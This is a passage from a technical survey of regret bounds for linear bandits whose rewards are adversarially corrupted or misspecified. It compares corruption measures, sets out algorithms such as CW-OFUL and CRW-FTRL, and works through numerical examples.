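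With d = 10 and C = 100, at most five arms can have 100 or more plays after 500 rounds. If the good arm is one of the others, the learner has seen only zeros, so it has no information about which arm is good. It has played the good arm fewer than 100 times and lost 1 in every other round, for a loss of more than 400. For any d and C, the same count gives a loss of about dC/2. If the good arm's position is random, the learner incurs this loss with probability at least ½.

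The bound √d·C∞ is consistent with this example if the learner draws its arms at random. An adversary who plans before the draw must include a deviation of 1 on the good arm in each of the 500 rounds. C∞ is then 500, more than the roughly 400 the learner has lost.

### Why the learner has to draw at random

If the learner in this example is deterministic, the adversary can predict when it will play the good arm and limit its deviations to those rounds. C∞ is then at most 100, as C is, but the learner still loses more than 400. For general d, the loss is about dC∞/2. Liu and colleagues conclude that every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order d√T + dC∞ in the worst case. This bound applies to the method of He and colleagues, which is deterministic because it always plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate, so a better analysis cannot improve the method's rate to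 √d·C∞.

It also applies to elimination algorithms that use the right proportions but follow a fixed schedule. Suppose the design gives each of 100 orthogonal arms a probability of 1 percent, and a phase lasts 10,000 rounds. One version plays each arm exactly 100 times in a fixed order, and another draws an arm from the design in every round. Both protect about equally well against noise. But with C∞ = 100, an adversary who knows the schedule can corrupt all 100 plays of the best arm and lower its average by 1. If the draws are random, an adversary who plans a deviation of 1 in each of 100 rounds affects about one play of the best arm, which lowers its average by about 0.01.

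The adversary may know the probabilities, as long as it does not know the outcome of the draw. Binjolkar and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare standard elimination, which matches its design by playing each action a set number of times, with an algorithm that samples. The choice between set numbers of plays and sampling hardly matters when the data is noisy but uncorrupted. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, and Bogunovic and colleagues describe standard versions that use set numbers of plays.

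### Hiding the best of many nearly orthogonal actions

Drawing actions at random cannot reduce the added regret per unit of C∞ below order √d, up to a logarithm. The proof needs far more than d actions, because with d orthogonal actions each unit of C∞ adds only 1 to the regret. Lattimore and colleagues use the fact that a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions. For k actions, there are k unit vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all at most about √(8 log k / d) in absolute value. Drawing the vectors at random from a sphere produces such a set with reasonable probability.

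With two million actions in about 11,600 dimensions, this limit is 0.1. Let a* be one of the actions, chosen at random, and let θ = 0.5a*. The true reward of a* is 0.5, and every other action has a true reward between −0.05 and 0.05. The adversary cancels these small rewards in every round, so that all actions except a* appear to give exactly 0, and it can do this without corrupting the reward of a*.

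The small rewards show how closely each action is aligned with a*, so the learner could use them to find a* if the adversary didn't change them to zero. Instead, it sees only zeros until it plays a*. In a million rounds it can try at most half of the actions, so with probability at least ½ it never finds a* and its regret is at least 0.45 per round, or 450,000 in total. The adversary's deviations are at most 0.05 per round, so C∞ is at most 50,000, and the regret in that case is at least nine times C∞.

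For general k and d, the ratio between regret and C∞ is about √(d/(8 log k)), provided that k is at least comparable to T. Here √d is about 108, so the logarithm, which the usual notation hides, makes a large difference to the constant. The adversary does not need to react to anything in this construction, since its deviations are the same in every round. Lattimore and colleagues state the result for a fixed reward function that is slightly nonlinear.

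They also show that a learner can avoid an exhaustive search if it accepts an error of order √d times the rewards' deviation from a linear function. Suppose there is no noise and every reward is within 0.01 of a linear function in d = 100 dimensions. The learner can then find an action within about 0.30 of the best by trying about 627 well-chosen actions, however many actions exist. To find an action within little more than 0.01 of the best, it may have to try more than 100,000.

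### When the true rewards also change

In an adversarial linear bandit, where θ can change in every round, elimination doesn't work, because an action that has done badly so far may still be the best over all T rounds. The learner instead keeps a probability distribution p_t over all actions. A common way to update it is follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which picks the distribution that maximizes the estimated total reward so far minus a penalty that keeps the distribution from concentrating too quickly.

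This removes the limit of d on the weights. In phased elimination, the design covers all remaining actions well, but a distribution that favors good actions may play others very rarely, so the learner has to give its few observations of them large weights. Let Σ_t = Σ_a p_t(a) a aᵀ, and let s_t(u) = √(uᵀΣ_t⁻¹u) be the uncertainty about action u. If the learner plays a unit vector u with probability p and all other actions are orthogonal to u, then s_t(u) = 1/√p, and each play of u has weight 1/p in the estimate of u's reward, as with importance weighting for separate arms.

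Against an adversary who does not see the draw, the expected error in the estimate for u is at most max_a |ε_t(a)|·s_t(u). Over all rounds, this adds up to at most C∞·S, where S is the largest uncertainty about u in any round. Liu and colleagues compensate for this error with a bonus that makes uncertain actions more attractive. The learner pays out the bonus only when the uncertainty exceeds its previous record, so that the total bonus for u is at least αS² for some chosen α. The part of the error that the bonus does not cover is at most

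C∞·S − αS² ≤ C∞²/(4α),

whatever S is. The bonus also distorts the learner's choices, at a cost of about αd up to a logarithm. This cost is moderate because the record rises mainly in directions that the learner rarely plays. Setting α = C∞/(2√d) makes the two costs equal, and their sum is √d·C∞. The total regret is then of order d√T + √d·C∞, the same as for a fixed θ.

However, there may be no efficient way to compute the bonus. The bonus in round t depends on the distribution p_t, and p_t depends on the bonus, so the learner has to solve for both at once. Liu and colleagues also give a version that avoids this step, but its corruption term is of order dC∞, up to logarithms.

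### An adversary who waits for rare actions

If the adversary sees the draw, the error bound is also multiplied by s_t(a_t), the uncertainty about the played action. The expected error for u in round t is at most s_t(u) times the average of s_t(a_t)·|ε_t(a_t)|. Liu and colleagues therefore keep s_t(a_t) small by redrawing whenever it exceeds about √d. To make this compatible with their bonus, they run the algorithm in a space that also includes the products of pairs of coordinates. This space has on the order of d² dimensions, and the resulting regret is √(d³T) + dC. The corruption term is optimal, but the term without corruption is √d times larger than necessary. They left open whether d√T + dC is possible.

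In October 2026, Di and Gu proved that it is. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, works directly with a list of K actions and changes the estimator so that a rare draw cannot disturb the estimates of all other actions. It assigns a radius R_i to each action x_i. When the learner draws action j, the observed reward enters the estimate for action i with weight

k(i, j) = x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / R_j, where G = Σ_l (p_l/R_l) x_l x_lᵀ.

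Dividing by R_j reduces the influence of rare draws. The same division inside G corrects for this reduction on average, so the estimate is still unbiased if there is no corruption. The algorithm chooses the radii so that x_lᵀG⁻¹x_l ≤ R_l² for every action l. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|k(i, j)| ≤ R_i·R_j/R_j = R_i.

Suppose the uncertainty is 2 for action i and 100 for a rarely played action j. With the usual estimator, one unit of corruption on a play of j could shift the estimate for i by up to 2 × 100 = 200. With the new estimator, the shift is at most the radius R_i, whichever action's play is corrupted. This radius can still be very large if the learner rarely plays i, so corruption can still be magnified.

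This makes it possible to cancel the error. The radii never decrease, so corruption can shift the total estimate for action i by at most C times its final radius. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, which raises this limit to 3C times the radius. It also adds a bonus of αR_i for action i, with α at least 3C plus an allowance for random error, so the bonus covers the largest shift that corruption can cause. When a radius grows, the larger bonus adds to the regret only in proportion to the probability of that action. Di and Gu show that these additions total αd, up to logarithmic factors. Since α contains 3C, this produces the term dC. Because of the adjusted weights, corruption enters the estimate of the learner's own average reward with weight 1, which adds at most C.

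For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC. For a continuous set, the learner can again use a fine grid. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the grid's size, so it becomes d√T + dC. A fixed θ is a special case of a changing one, so the lower bounds for fixed θ still apply. Letting an opponent choose the rewards therefore does not increase the worst-case regret under either measure, up to logarithms.

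The table lists the main bounds for a learner who knows the budget, omitting logarithmic factors other than log K.

| True rewards | Measure | Regret | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed θ | C | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C | Bogunovic and colleagues | Corruption term improved |
| Fixed θ | C | d√T + dC | He and colleagues | Optimal |
| Fixed θ | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Liu and colleagues | Optimal |
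| New θ every round | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Liu and colleagues | Optimal, but may be slow to compute |
| New θ every round | C | √(d³T) + dC | Liu and colleagues | First term improved |
| New θ every round | C | d³√T + d^(5/2)·C | Liu and colleagues | Runs in polynomial time |
| New θ every round | C | d√T + dC | Di and Gu | Optimal, but slow for continuous action sets |

With d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the 2024 bound of √(d³T) + dC is uninformative because it is at least 1,000,000, the number of rounds, even without corruption. The new bound of d√T + dC is 100,000 plus 100 per unit of corruption. But CRW-FTRL has to keep a probability for every action on its grid, and a 10-dimensional grid with 100 points along each axis has 10²⁰ actions. The polynomial-time algorithm by Liu and colleagues avoids such a grid, but for d = 100 its bound becomes informative only after more than 10¹² rounds. Whether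 an efficient algorithm can achieve d√T + dC is still open.

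## Adding, squaring or counting deviations over rounds

C and C∞ are both 100 whether an adversary raises every reward by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds or by 1 in only 100 of them. The sum of the squared deviations is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. Results on contextual problems and misspecified models often use squares, or only the largest deviation, so we must convert them before comparing them with bounds in C or C∞.

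### Squared and uniform measures

The squared measures are

C_sq = √(T Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²),

C_sq,∞ = √(T Σ_t max_a ε_t(a)²),

and the uniform measure uses only the largest deviation over all rounds and actions:

C_ms = T · max_{t,a} |ε_t(a)|.

The factor T under the square root puts the squared measures on the same scale as the sums. For the bias of 0.01 on every action in every round, all five measures equal 100.

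Wei and colleagues define C^a as T times the arithmetic mean of the rounds' corruption levels, and C^r as T times their root mean square. In linear bandits, they define a round's level as its largest deviation over all actions, so C^a is C∞ and C^r is C_sq,∞. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the factor T and calls C_sq,∞/T the average misspecification level.

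The five measures satisfy

C ≤ {C∞, C_sq} ≤ C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms.

The largest deviation in a round is at least the deviation on the played action, so C ≤ C∞ and C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ_t x_t)² ≤ T Σ_t x_t² for any T numbers. Setting x_t = |ε_t(a_t)| gives C ≤ C_sq, and setting x_t = max_a |ε_t(a)| gives C∞ ≤ C_sq,∞. The sum of T squares is at most T times the largest square, so C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms.

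Either C∞ or C_sq can be larger. C∞ is larger if the adversary plans deviations on actions that the learner rarely plays, and C_sq is larger if a few rounds contain all the corruption. If no deviation exceeds 1, squaring doesn't increase any of them, so C_sq is at most √(TC). For example, if T = 10,000 and C = 100, C_sq is between 100 and 1,000. It is 100 if the played deviations all have the same size, and 1,000 if each is either 0 or 1.

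An upper bound on regret in terms of one measure also holds for every larger measure, and a lower bound also holds for every smaller one. The construction with nearly orthogonal actions forces regret of order √d·C_ms, up to a logarithmic factor, because its deviations do not change over time. So no algorithm can improve on a factor of √d with C∞, C_sq or C_sq,∞ either.

### Squares from regression

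Suppose a learner has played a_1, …, a_n and predicts the reward of action b by least squares. With G = Σ_s a_s a_sᵀ, the prediction gives the reward from round s the weight w_s = bᵀG⁻¹a_s. Corruption shifts the prediction by Σ_s w_s ε_s(a_s), and the squared weights add up to bᵀG⁻¹b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|Σ_s w_s ε_s(a_s)| ≤ √(Σ_s ε_s(a_s)²) · √(bᵀG⁻¹b).

The last factor is the learner's uncertainty about b. LinUCB, the standard optimistic method for linear bandits, also known as OFUL, already adds a multiple of this uncertainty to every prediction and plays the action with the highest total. If the learner knows a limit on the sum of squares, it can protect itself by raising the multiple by √(Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²). The uncertainties of the played actions add up to about √(dT) over T rounds, up to a logarithm, so the extra regret is of order

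√(Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²) · √(dT) = √d·C_sq.

Liu and colleagues reach the same bound by changing one step in a proof by Takemura and colleagues. The original proof replaces every deviation with the largest one before applying the inequality, which gives √d·C_ms.

The inequality overstates the effect of rare, large deviations. Suppose the learner has played each of 25 orthogonal actions 100 times and estimates each action's reward by its average. The squared deviations for one action sum to 1 if its rewards deviate by 0.1 on all 100 plays, or by 1 on a single play. The inequality bounds the shift in the estimate by 0.1 in both cases. The repeated deviation shifts the estimate by 0.1, but the single large one shifts it by only 0.01.

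A sharper proof cannot always remove this excess. Wei and colleagues show that a direct extension of LinUCB can have regret of order √(CT) when an adversary corrupts only C rounds. With 100 corrupted rounds out of 10,000, this is 1,000, ten times the total corruption. Phased elimination avoids the problem when the action set is fixed. For changing action sets, Wei and colleagues avoided it only with a method too slow to run in practice, and He and colleagues later found an efficient one.

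Foster and colleagues use no bonus for uncertainty. They turn any algorithm that predicts rewards online into a bandit algorithm by drawing actions from a distribution with a tuning parameter γ. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) restates their central inequality. In each round, the expected reward lost against any fixed action is at most

d/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared prediction error on the drawn action).

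Let E be the total squared prediction error over T rounds. The regret is then at most dT/γ + γE/4, and the best γ makes this bound √(dTE). Without corruption, regression keeps E near d log T, and corruption adds a constant times Σ_t ε_t(a_t)². The regret is therefore of order d√T + √d·C_sq, up to logarithms. The deviations are squared because the regression minimizes squared loss.

The best γ depends on the amount of corruption. Foster and colleagues avoid having to know C_sq,∞ by combining several copies of the algorithm with different settings, and obtain regret of order d√T + √d·C_sq,∞. Their result assumes that the adversary does not react to the learner.

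No such guarantee is possible with C_sq. In the two-arm example that rules out linear dependence on an unknown C, the adversary lowers the better arm's reward by 0.25 in at most 8,000 of a million rounds. The squared deviations sum to at most 500, so C_sq is at most about 22,400 and √d·C_sq about 31,600, but the regret is at least 124,000. In this example C_sq grows like T^(3/4) and the regret grows like T, so constant and logarithmic factors cannot make up the difference.

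### Squares from a bonus in every round

Squares can also come from the bonus that cancels the error from corruption in an adversarial linear bandit. With ε_t for the largest deviation in round t, the expected error in the estimate for action u is at most ε_t·s_t(u), where s_t(u) is again the uncertainty about u. An earlier design pays a bonus of α·s_t(u)² in every round. In each round, the part of the error that remains is at most

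ε_t·s_t(u) − α·s_t(u)² ≤ ε_t²/(4α),

which adds up to Σ_t ε_t²/(4α). The bonus also costs the learner αd per round, because the average of s_t(a)² over its own draws is d. The total is

Σ_t ε_t²/(4α) + αdT,

and the best choice of α makes this √(dT Σ_t ε_t²), which is √d·C_sq,∞.

Liu and colleagues replaced this design with the cumulative bonus described earlier, which grows only when the learner's uncertainty exceeds its previous maximum. The bonus totals about αd over all rounds instead of αd per round, which is how they obtain √d·C∞.

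The two designs perform equally well against a constant bias. Against the burst of 100 corrupted rounds, with d = 25, the corruption term is 5 × 100 = 500 with the cumulative bonus and 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 with the bonus in every round. A learner that adds a bonus in every round cannot tell which rounds are corrupted, so it also guards against corruption in the 9,900 clean ones.

*Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) uses a bonus in every round for adversarial problems with changing action sets. For a known misspecification level ε, it sets α to d/√t + ε/√d in round t. The second term, ε/√d, is the best α from the calculation above, up to a constant, when every deviation equals ε.

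### Three attacks with the same C

The table compares three attacks with T = 10,000, d = 25 and C = 100. The last three columns give the corruption terms of the best bounds for a fixed θ and fixed actions, without constants and logarithms.

| Attack | C | C∞ | C_sq | C_sq,∞ | C_ms | dC | √d·C∞ | √d·C_sq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias: 0.01 on all actions in every round | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 500 | 500 |
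| Burst: 1 on all actions in 100 rounds | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Single target: 1 planned in every round on one action, which the learner plays 100 times | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

For the constant bias, √d·C∞ and √d·C_sq are tied for the tightest at 500. For the burst, √d·C∞ is the tightest at 500. For the single target, dC is the tightest at 2,500, and √d·C∞ is useless because it exceeds 10,000, the most the learner can lose with rewards between 0 and 1. All the bounds also contain d√T, which is 2,500 here, so increasing the corruption term from 500 to 2,500 increases the total only from 3,000 to 5,000.

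√d·C_sq can be tighter than both other bounds, although it isn't in any of these attacks. Suppose the adversary plans a deviation of 0.04 in every round on an action that the learner plays 2,500 times. Then C is again 100, C∞ is 400 and C_sq is 200, so dC is 2,500, √d·C∞ is 2,000 and √d·C_sq is 1,000. In general, if the corrupted plays make up a fraction q of all rounds and have equal deviations, C_sq equals C/√q, so √d·C_sq is smaller than dC whenever q is above 1/d, which is 4 percent here.

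The squared measure is more useful when the action set changes from round to round. Liu and colleagues list as an open problem whether an algorithm can achieve √d·C∞ in that setting, where the best bound they cite is dC∞. Without the √d·C∞ column, the tightest bound is √d·C_sq against the constant bias, at 500 instead of 2,500, and dC against the burst, at 2,500.

### Counting corrupted rounds

A count of corrupted rounds ignores the size of the deviations. The count is 10,000 for the constant bias and 100 for the burst. For the single target, it is 100 if only deviations on the action the learner plays are included, and 10,000 if planned deviations on other actions are included too.

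Counting corrupted rounds is natural when feedback is not a number. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner who watches someone else choose and tries to infer what that person values. For example, a shop might watch which items a customer takes from the current stock. A round is corrupted if the customer's choice is not the best available by their own values. With d items and C corrupted rounds, regret is of order (C + 1)·d log d in the class of choice problems that Oki and Sakaue consider. The learner does not need to know C, and the bound does not grow with T.

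The algorithm detects corruption by looking for contradictions in the customer's choices. If the customer takes an apple when a pear was available, the algorithm records that the apple is worth more than the pear. If it also records that the pear is worth more than a plum and the plum more than the apple, at least one of these choices must have been corrupted. The algorithm then discards its records and restarts. Each restart requires a new corrupted round, so there are at most C restarts. This method would not work with noisy rewards, because a good arm can give a low reward without any corruption.

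The count also doesn't reflect the size of each mistake. A customer who takes an item worth slightly less than the best one adds as much to the count as a customer who takes the worst. Oki and Sakaue mention earlier work that instead adds up the value lost through corrupted choices, so small mistakes add little to the total. The regret bounds in that work contain a factor of log T, and combining its measure with a bound that does not grow with T is an open problem.

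Foster and colleagues convert a count of corrupted rounds into a bound on the squared measure. If an adversary corrupts C rounds by at most 1 each, the average squared deviation is at most C/T, so C_sq,∞ is at most √(CT). The √(CT) terms in the literature come from this conversion. For 100 corrupted rounds out of 10,000, the bound is 1,000.

### Clipping a huge deviation

One extreme observation can dominate every measure except the count. If an adversary adds 1,000 to a single reward in 10,000 rounds, C is 1,000, C_sq is 100,000 and C_ms is 10 million. But a learner given the range of genuine observations can detect that this one is outside it.

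Di and Gu consider mean rewards between −1 and 1 and noise between −1 and 1, so a genuine observation lies between −2 and 2. The learner clips each reading, replacing anything above 2 with 2 and anything below −2 with −2. If the adversary raises a genuine observation of 0.5 to 1,000.5, the learner uses 2, and the deviation is only 1.5. The largest possible deviation is 4, which occurs when a genuine −2 becomes 2. A corruption of size |c_t| therefore changes the value the learner uses by at most min{|c_t|, 4}. For the single extreme reading, clipping lowers C to at most 4, C_sq to at most 400 and C_ms to at most 40,000.

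Clipping never makes a deviation larger, because the uncorrupted observation is already inside the range. The learner also does not have to decide which observations are corrupted. If the noise is unbounded but large values are very unlikely, Wei and colleagues extend the range on both sides by a constant times log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With high probability, any observation outside this wider range is corrupted.

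With clipping, a limit on the number of corrupted rounds also limits the sum. If the adversary corrupts at most N rounds, C is at most 4N under Di and Gu's assumptions, so the learner can run an algorithm for known C with a budget of 4N. Clipping does not remove a constant bias of 0.01, because almost every biased reading stays inside the normal range.

### Misspecification as permanent corruption

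A linear model is rarely exact. Suppose the true average reward of action a is f(a) = a·θ + Δ(a), where Δ(a) is the error of the best linear fit. The learner then observes the same rewards as in a linear bandit with average rewards a·θ and an adversary who adds Δ(a) in every round. If the largest error is ε, then C∞, C_sq,∞ and C_ms all equal εT.

For fixed actions, the regret bound of Lattimore and colleagues has a misspecification term of order √d·εT, which is √d·C_ms, up to a factor of log T that disappears if the learner knows ε. With d = 25 and ε = 0.01, this term allows a loss of 0.05 per round and exceeds the bound's d√T term after d/ε² = 250,000 rounds.

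The uniform measure also covers errors that change from round to round. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* obtains the same term for such errors, as long as no deviation exceeds ε. But the bound depends only on the largest deviation, so the burst of 100 rounds has the same C_ms, 10,000, as a deviation of 1 in all 10,000 rounds.

Unmodified LinUCB can do much worse than √d·ε per round when the available actions change. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with θ = (½, −½). In the first half of the game, the only available action is (0.01, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.01) in even rounds. The linear model gives these actions rewards of 0.005 and −0.005, but errors of 0.01 turn the true rewards into −0.005 and 0.005. LinUCB's estimate of θ therefore ends up close to (−½, ½).

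In the second half, the learner can choose between (2, 1), with a reward of 0.5, and (0, 0), with a reward of 0. It predicts a reward of −0.5 for (2, 1). If the first half was long enough, the bonus for uncertainty is too small to change the ranking, so the learner always plays (0, 0) and loses 0.5 per round. The average loss over both halves is 0.25 per round, whereas √d·ε is 0.014.

Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding a second bonus, ε·Σ_s |aᵀG⁻¹a_s|, which is the most that errors of size ε can shift the prediction for a. The misspecification term then returns to √d·εT, up to a logarithm, but the learner must know ε. They left the case of an unknown ε open, and Foster and colleagues solved it.

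Misspecification differs from corruption in that the error Δ(a) is part of the reward the learner really earns, whereas a corrupted reward is fake, so regret ignores it. Switching from regret on a·θ to regret on f changes the total by at most 2εT. This change is small beside √d·εT, but it can matter a great deal when the bound uses C.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows this with an error on a single arm. The proof starts from a truly linear problem with about √T arms. An algorithm whose regret is of order d√T on every linear problem can play the suboptimal arms only about √T times in total, so it hardly plays some of them. If the true reward f of one such arm is much higher than the linear model predicts, that arm is the best, but the algorithm still rarely plays it. Its regret on f therefore grows in proportion to T, while C stays tiny because C only counts the error in rounds when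 that arm is played. The bound d√T + dC still holds for regret measured with the linear rewards a·θ, but not for regret on f.

### Errors proportional to an action's suboptimality

This failure requires an error on the best arm. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, exclude such errors by limiting the error on each action to a multiple of its suboptimality:

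|f(a) − a·θ| ≤ ρ·(f* − f(a)),

where f* is the reward of the best action and ρ is less than 1. Suppose the best film has an average reward of 0.8 and ρ is 0.1. For a film with an average reward of 0.3, the linear model may be off by 0.05, but for one with 0.78 it may be off by only 0.002. The linear model therefore has the same best action as f and gives it the correct reward. This assumption suits a model that someone has fitted carefully to good actions and only roughly to bad ones.

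Adding up the condition over the actions played gives

C = Σ_t |f(a_t) − a_t·θ| ≤ ρ Σ_t (f* − f(a_t)) = ρ·Reg,

where Reg is the regret on the true rewards. The corruption is therefore small if the regret is small. Liu and colleagues use this to apply algorithms for corrupted rewards to misspecified models. Since the linear model is correct at the best action, Reg exceeds the regret on the linear rewards by at most C, and hence by at most ρ·Reg. With the bound d√T + dC for the linear rewards, this gives

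Reg ≤ d√T + dρ·Reg + ρ·Reg,

up to constants and logarithms. If ρ is well below 1/d, we can move the terms with Reg to the left. With d = 25, T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.01, we get 0.74·Reg ≤ 25,000, so Reg is at most about 33,800. With ρ = 0.05, the factor dρ is 1.25 and the inequality says nothing.

The learner must choose a corruption budget before it knows its regret. In this example it can use ρ × 33,800 = 338. Suppose the corruption first exceeded 338 in some round. Until then the budget was sufficient, so the regret was within its bound and the corruption could not have reached 338, apart from a small margin for the last round. The budget is therefore sufficient for the whole game. This argument requires an algorithm whose guarantee holds after every round, not only at the end.

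The reduction depends on measuring deviations on the played actions and adding them without squares. C∞ does not fall as the learner improves, because it includes errors on bad actions the learner no longer plays. C_sq does fall, but too slowly. If no gap exceeds 1, C_sq is at most ρ√(T·Reg), and solving Reg ≤ d√T + √d·ρ√(T·Reg) leaves a term of order dρ²T, which is linear in T.

The factor d in dC limits ρ to about 1/d. This factor protects against an adversary who concentrates corruption on the plays with the largest weights. Misspecification errors don't concentrate this way, because an action has the same error every time the learner plays it. Their effect on a prediction therefore depends on the average weight, which is at most √d.

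Liu and colleagues use this in a phased elimination algorithm that tolerates ρ up to a constant times 1/√d. Let g be the largest suboptimality among the remaining actions. The errors on these actions are at most ρg, so they shift a prediction by at most about 2√d·ρg, which is at most g/32 when ρ ≤ 1/(64√d). Each phase is four times as long as the one before, which halves the error from noise. The learner can then keep the best action and discard enough others to halve g, which also halves the misspecification error in the next phase. The regret is of order d√T, as if the model were exactly linear. For d = 10,000, the tolerated ρ rises from order 0.0001 to order 0.01.

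Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, independently reached the same order, also with phased elimination. They show that LinUCB needs no modification when ρ is at most of order 1/(d√(log T)). Their elimination algorithm changes its plan only about log T times, which helps when deploying a new plan takes a lot of time or money. If the best action beats all others by a constant gap, the elimination algorithm's regret grows only like log T.

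No algorithm can tolerate a ρ much larger than 1/√d. In the earlier example with two million nearly orthogonal actions in about 11,600 dimensions, suppose that every action except the best has a true reward of 0, so no adversary has to hide their linear rewards. The linear model is then off by at most 0.05 on actions that are 0.5 worse than the best, so ρ is 0.1, and finding the best action is as hard as before. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T once ρ reaches √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)). This disproved a conjecture by Liu, Yin and Wang that algorithms could tolerate some constant ρ in every dimension.

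A related condition compares the largest error with the smallest gap, Δ, between the best action and any other. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) allow the available actions to change and find a threshold of about Δ/√d. If the largest error is below this threshold, their algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ, up to logarithms, as in a truly linear problem. Efficient learning is impossible above the threshold. With d = 25 and Δ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.04, ignoring logarithms. The algorithm runs its regression only on observations with high uncertainty, which limits how many misspecified rewards can enter the estimate.

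## Weighting observations by uncertainty and noise variance

Phased elimination has to play the same few actions many times, so it does not work when the action set changes every round. The standard method for that setting is LinUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to its least-squares predictions.

LinUCB does not account for corruption. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, cite a result by Garcelon and colleagues that an attacker can make a linear contextual bandit algorithm take whichever action the attacker wants in almost every round, with a total corruption that grows only like log T. A learner that knows the corruption budget can use a larger exploration bonus to compensate, but this does not always work.

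### Why a larger bonus is not enough

Wei and colleagues use a one-dimensional, noiseless example to prove the √(CT) regret of LinUCB with a larger bonus. Actions are numbers, and action a has reward a·θ with θ = 1. Suppose the learner chooses between −1 and 1 in the first 100 rounds, and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the remaining 9,900. In the first 100 rounds, the adversary reverses the sign of every reward, as if θ were −1. Each reversal changes the reward by 2, so the total corruption is 200 under both C and C∞.

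In least squares, an observation of action a counts in proportion to a². The 100 corrupted rounds provide 100 units of evidence that θ is −1, while each later round provides only 0.01 units that θ is 1. Offsetting the corrupted rounds would take 10,000 uncorrupted ones, but only 9,900 remain. The estimate therefore stays negative to the end, and the learner keeps choosing the negative action. It loses 2 per round during the corrupted rounds and 0.2 per round afterwards, for a total of about 2,180, or about eleven times the corruption.

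A larger bonus does not help here. An action's bonus depends on its size, and the two available actions always have the same size, so both get the same bonus and the learner chooses between them by the sign of its estimate. It fails even if it knows the corruption budget exactly.

With N corrupted rounds and later actions of size x, the learner needs about N/x² uncorrupted rounds to recover and incurs regret 2x in each. Smaller actions make the error last longer but add less regret per round. The worst size is √(N/T), where the error lasts until about the end of the game and the regret is of order √(NT).

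### Giving less weight to unfamiliar actions

In the example, the corrupted observations did so much damage because they came from large actions about which the learner knew little. He and colleagues reduce the weight of such observations. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL, after the other name for LinUCB), computes the uncertainty about the action it has just played,

s_t = √(a_tᵀ G_t⁻¹ a_t), with G_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} w_i a_i a_iᵀ,

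and gives the observation the weight

w_t = min(1, α/s_t).

Here λ is a small constant that makes G_t invertible, and α is a threshold that the learner chooses. If α is 0.1, an observation with uncertainty 0.05 gets full weight and one with uncertainty 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. The learner then estimates θ by weighted least squares and otherwise proceeds like LinUCB, without having to decide which observations are corrupted.

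To see what the weights achieve, let c_i be the change that the adversary makes to the observed reward in round i. In round t, this changes the prediction for an action b by w_i·bᵀG_t⁻¹a_i·c_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most

|c_i| · w_i · (uncertainty about a_i) · (uncertainty about b).

The uncertainty about a_i can only fall as more data arrive, so its product with w_i stays at most α. Summed over all rounds, corruption therefore changes the prediction for b by at most αC times the uncertainty about b. Without the weights, the factor in this bound is of order C instead of αC. The learner then needs a bonus proportional to C in every round, so C multiplies √T in the regret bound.

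Noise changes the prediction by about √d times the uncertainty about b, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bonus of β times the uncertainty, with β = √d + αC, therefore covers the error from both noise and corruption. He et al. set α to about √d/C, which makes β about 2√d, so the bonus is larger than it would be without corruption by at most a constant factor.

The price is that the learner discards some information, and this produces the term dC. The regret in round t is at most 2β·s_t, and the sum of w_t·s_t² over all rounds is at most about d, up to a logarithm. We can bound the rounds with full and reduced weight separately:

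- If w_t = 1, the squared uncertainties sum to about d. The uncertainties themselves then sum to at most √(dT), and multiplying by β gives d√T.
- If w_t < 1, then w_t·s_t = α, so s_t equals w_t·s_t²/α. These uncertainties sum to at most d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC.

The regret is therefore of order d√T + dC. The earlier method of Wei and colleagues, which was too slow to run, had a bound of d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞. With d = 10, each unit of corruption adds 10 to the new bound, compared with 10,000 to the earlier one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

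In the one-dimensional example, the formulas of He and colleagues give α = 0.01 for a budget of 200, if the noise level and the limit on θ are both set to 1. While the weight is below 1, an observation of action a counts in proportion to |a| instead of a². The 100 corrupted rounds now provide about 1.25 units of evidence in total, and each later round provides between 0.0015 and 0.0019. The learner recovers after about 740 uncorrupted rounds and loses about 350 in total, instead of 2,180. Making the later actions smaller no longer helps the adversary much, because if their size is x, recovery takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/x and each round adds 2x to the loss, so the total stays of the same order.

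### The gap between dC∞ and √d·C∞

Since C is never larger than C∞, CW-OFUL also has regret of at most order d√T + dC∞. When C∞ is unknown, He and colleagues obtain the same bound by running copies of CW-OFUL under the model selection method of Wei and colleagues.

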